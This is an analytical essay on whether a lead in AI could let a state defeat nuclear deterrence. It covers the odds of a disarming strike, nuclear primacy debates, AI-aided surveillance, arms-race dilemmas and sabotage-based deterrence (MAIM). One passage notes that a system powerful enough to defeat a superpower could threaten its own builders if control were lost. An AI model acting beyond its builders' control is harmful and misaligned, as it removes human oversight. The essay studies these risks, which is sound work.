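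Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage. Subnuclear dominance might still win wars against countries without nuclear weapons, or push a nuclear rival out of disputed territory. But the line between the two is blurred, because a government whose electricity and water had failed nationwide might well see a threat to its survival and prepare to use its nuclear weapons. Rivals' arsenals would therefore limit how far a state could exploit even its non-nuclear superiority.

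Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think tank and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed these limits in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Winter-Levy argues that between nuclear powers, the side that cares more about the outcome and will run more risk tends to prevail over the side with more resources. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over matters that Russia considers vital, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war.

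Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state with the only superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the Spanish overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Cortés depended on local allies and smallpox, and the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed state, had no way to strike back at Spain.

### What a disarming strike would require

Lalwani lists three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry orders to it, or shoot down whatever the victim launches. Each is so difficult that an attacker would probably have to combine them. That would mean locating the silos, submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, hitting them at nearly the same moment, delaying any order to retaliate, and intercepting the missiles that escaped.

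*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, adds the possibility of persuading the defender not to retaliate. The attacker would advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. This would avoid the technical problems, but it would fail if the defender ever decided that it had lost enough to justify retaliating.

A disarming strike must be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose a rival has 200 launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and two survive on average.

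| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Missile defence can compensate for some failures to destroy launchers. If each launcher carries one warhead and the defence stops nine out of ten warheads, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher has an 82 percent chance of suffering no retaliation. But Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and the same defence would let about 20 of those through.

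The results change if failures are correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. An attacker might rely on one surveillance system to find all 200 launchers. In 99 cases out of 100, the system works perfectly and no launchers survive. In the remaining case, the enemy has fooled it and all 200 survive. The average is still two survivors, but the chance of destroying every launcher is 99 percent instead of 13 percent.

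Correlation can therefore help an attacker willing to accept a small risk of total disaster, though it also makes that risk harder to estimate. Tests against individual targets can show how often a missile misses, but they may not reveal that the enemy has found a way to deceive the whole system.

### American nuclear superiority

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that the United States has at times been much closer to being able to disarm a nuclear rival than most people think. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), they also say the country benefited from its nuclear superiority early in the Cold War, including in the dispute over Berlin.

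In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia, using the kind of calculation that had shown such attacks to be hopeless during the Cold War. In their model, the attack could destroy Russia's entire long-range arsenal. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, concluded that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm any rival with a first strike. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.)

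Their argument depends heavily on accuracy. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's 2017 summary of their work, gives one American submarine-launched warhead a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance three decades later. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying one silo, an attacker would need 49 warheads at the 1985 rate and two at the later rate. For 200 silos, the total falls from 9,800 warheads to 400.

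This calculation assumes that warheads miss independently. If the first missed because of an error in the attacker's data about the target, the second would probably miss too. Silos are also the easiest targets, because they don't move. But Lieber and Press note that the United States managed to follow every Soviet missile submarine on patrol for periods of the Cold War. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But he doesn't think the navy ever came close to making a disarming strike possible.

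Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, objected that the nuclear primacy claim rested on questionable assumptions about Russia's forces. Lieber and Press had pointed out that Russia had 58 percent fewer long-range land-based missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union once had. They also accepted that an attack would probably fail if Russian forces were on alert. This seriously limits the use of primacy as leverage, because a rival is most likely to put its forces on alert during a crisis.

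*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) questioned the value of U.S. primacy. Jeffrey Lantis pointed out that it had not helped the United States slow China's military modernisation or stop North Korea and Iran from pursuing their nuclear programmes. Tom Sauer argued that one accurate, invulnerable weapon is enough to deter an attack. China had only about 30 weapons that could reach another continent, and seemed to accept that.

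In 2006 Lieber and Press described China's nuclear modernisation as glacial, but China has since decided to build many more nuclear weapons. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) reports that China was on course to double its arsenal from about 350 to 700 deliverable warheads within a few years, and that the Pentagon expected at least 1,500 by 2035. China may have several reasons for this buildup, but we would expect a government that feared a disarming strike to do the same. If the United States did have something close to nuclear primacy in 2006, it seems to have gained little from it before the buildup began.

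### How AI could help an attacker

The AI writer Govind Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence where earlier advantages did not. Pimpale sees cost, more than physics, as the main obstacle to a disarming strike. A country needs many sensors to watch an enemy's launchers constantly and many interceptors to stop a large number of missiles. If AI made these much cheaper to design and build, a rich country could afford systems that are now too expensive.

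In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects AI to automate much of software and design work by the mid-2030s. That may be too late for software, since AI already writes a great deal of code, but a state would still have to manufacture the sensors and interceptors. He considers the United States and China the only plausible attackers. He sees Russia only as a possible target because it has no AI industry of its own.

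Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack would be a surprise one in peacetime, when most nuclear weapons are at known silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, and only a few submarines are at sea. Alliances make the task harder, because an attacker might have to disarm several countries at once.

AI could help with surveillance sooner than with missile defence. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search this material for mobile launchers and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb. This would need no new factories or weapons, so a rival might not notice that its launchers had become easier to find.

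### Concealment, countermeasures and the lack of a test

Winter-Levy and Lalwani still think nuclear deterrence will probably survive, mainly because the attacker has to solve every part of the problem at once, while the defender only has to preserve a few weapons or make the attacker doubt its information.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly works under water. Sonar has to detect a very quiet submarine amid the noise of shipping and the sea. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones. Defenders could also jam the sensors or broadcast recordings of submarines as decoys. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

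AI makes mobile launchers easier to find because it is good at searching images. But their owners can hide them under nets, build decoys, move them faster or, in a crisis, attack the satellites used to find them. Most of these measures are cheap and don't require advanced AI, so a state that had fallen far behind in AI could still use them.

Missile defence faces a similar imbalance, because a decoy usually costs much less than another interceptor. Winter-Levy says an American system could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If AI made that system ten times cheaper, it would still cost $350 billion and be too small to stop Russia's missiles. Pimpale's argument therefore holds only if AI reduces the cost of interceptors much faster than rivals can add decoys and warheads. Even a perfect missile shield might not stop an underwater drone or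 a bomb smuggled into the country.

Attacks on command networks are harder to judge. Lalwani says the American network consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. AI might find a way to break into these networks, but it could also help defenders repair the weaknesses. Cutting off a government from its forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

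An attacker also couldn't test the whole plan. It could practise against models of an enemy's network or against its own submarines, but the models would leave out whatever the enemy had kept secret, and a rehearsal against the real network might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president might doubt it, because believing it would mean trusting both the claimed success rate for each launcher and the assumption that the enemy hadn't deceived the whole system.

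#### How much retaliation is too much?

Experts disagree about whether a strike has to be perfect. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal would achieve very little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. American policy has long pursued damage limitation instead, on the view that the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 is important.

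The difference is real, but it may not make an attack attractive. A government that expected to lose two cities would need a very strong reason to strike, and because two is only an average, it could lose more. Damage limitation could matter more as leverage. A rival that believes the leading state could survive a nuclear war may give way sooner in a crisis. It may also build more weapons or give more commanders the authority to launch them, which would make accidents more likely.

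#### A temporary window

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident that deterrence would hold if AI improves extremely fast. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage with how quickly rivals adapt. If the leading state's AI could find rivals' hidden launchers within weeks, and the rivals needed a year to hide them again, the leading state would have a window in which to attack.

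A window of advantage is more likely to come from better analysis of existing data than from new equipment. Rivals would probably see thousands of new sensors or interceptors and respond before the equipment was ready, but they might miss a software breakthrough. The government that made the breakthrough would still need time to check the results, plan an attack and decide whether to trust the plan. Some problems may also remain too hard for any AI. A lead of a few months seems unlikely to be enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, although nobody can rule it out.

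Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that if deterrence survives, the winner of an AI race will not be able to rule the losers, and that if it fails, everyone will be in danger. Governments can't know in advance which will happen. They may act on their fears long before anyone has a system that could carry out a disarming strike.

### Why racing could provoke an attack

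In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence also make the race dangerous. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. If so, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might then launch a limited attack on the project before completion, accepting the risk of nuclear war to avoid permanent insecurity.

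Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, which contradicts the case for racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rivals might think they could still win, in which case the leader can't count on winning.

Today's rivals probably think they can win, since their publicly known models are only months behind. This reduces the danger for now, but the danger would grow if one country moved clearly ahead, which is what supporters of a race want.

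If the same assumptions hold, losing control of the technology would be more dangerous. A system that could defeat another superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it, and a race would leave less time to make it safe. Whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power at home, which courts and elections might be unable to check.

Because Katzke and Futerman start from their opponents' assumptions, their argument does not apply to people who reject those assumptions. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, can support American leadership in AI without expecting a decisive advantage. The argument is also weaker for uncertain governments, since one that sees a 10 percent chance of being dominated has much less reason to risk war than one that is sure of it. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States considered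 crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not.

Still, advocates of a race can increase their rivals' fears by talking openly about domination. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written about using AI to secure "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". A Chinese official who took this seriously could feel threatened without knowing whether AI could provide that superiority.

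#### The trust dilemma

Supporters of racing often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view with illustrative scores. The table shows one state's scores, where higher is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | 0 |
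| This state races | 4 | 2 |

Katzke and Futerman think that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, because it could lead to an attack or a loss of control. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to.

Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. A state that races then scores 2 whatever its rival does, while one that holds back scores 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. Holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too.

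Katzke and Futerman therefore want an agreement that each side can verify. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. This seems too optimistic, because companies train advanced models on the same kinds of chips that they use to serve customers. An inspector could count the chips more easily than tell what they were used for.

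### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to act against a state that seeks a strategic monopoly, but they hope the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each major power would know that if it tried to dominate the others with AI, they would disable its project.

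Rivals could begin by spying on the project. They could then secretly damage its training runs, for example by corrupting data or causing chips to fail. If that did not work, they could openly attack data centres or power plants, first through computer networks and then perhaps with missiles. Finally, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this is already the situation between the superpowers, but that careful management is needed. They want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them. AI might eventually carry out some inspections and report whether a project followed the rules, without revealing the project's secrets. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think it would be impossible to hide and would invite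 attack.

Rivals may not know when an AI project has become dangerous. Large AI data centres are much easier to find than the Soviet atomic plants were in 1949, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies would be simple. But a satellite photograph doesn't show whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to improve the next model. Without a clear threshold, a rival could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

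A leading state might also try to protect its computers by putting them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it. The delay is a more convincing objection than the cost, since the leading technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

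The threat of a missile attack is harder to believe, because nuclear deterrence, if it survives, protects the leader's data centres as well as its cities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary because secret cyberattacks could do enough damage. Training runs often go wrong in unexpected ways, so the victim might not realise it had been attacked. This makes retaliation less likely, but it also weakens deterrence, because sabotage can't deter a government that doesn't notice it.

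MAIM also imposes a much smaller penalty than nuclear retaliation. A country that fails to disarm a nuclear rival may lose its cities, while one whose AI project is sabotaged loses money and time and can try again from a backup. Hendrycks and colleagues give the computer worm Stuxnet as an example of sabotage, but it damaged machines at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant without ending Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it would give states time to agree on inspections.

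A delay could help rivals, particularly if the leader is only months ahead. But sabotage may become harder as the project advances, because the leader could use its AI to help find and fix weaknesses in its networks. Rivals who expect this have a reason to attack early, when they know least about what the project can do.
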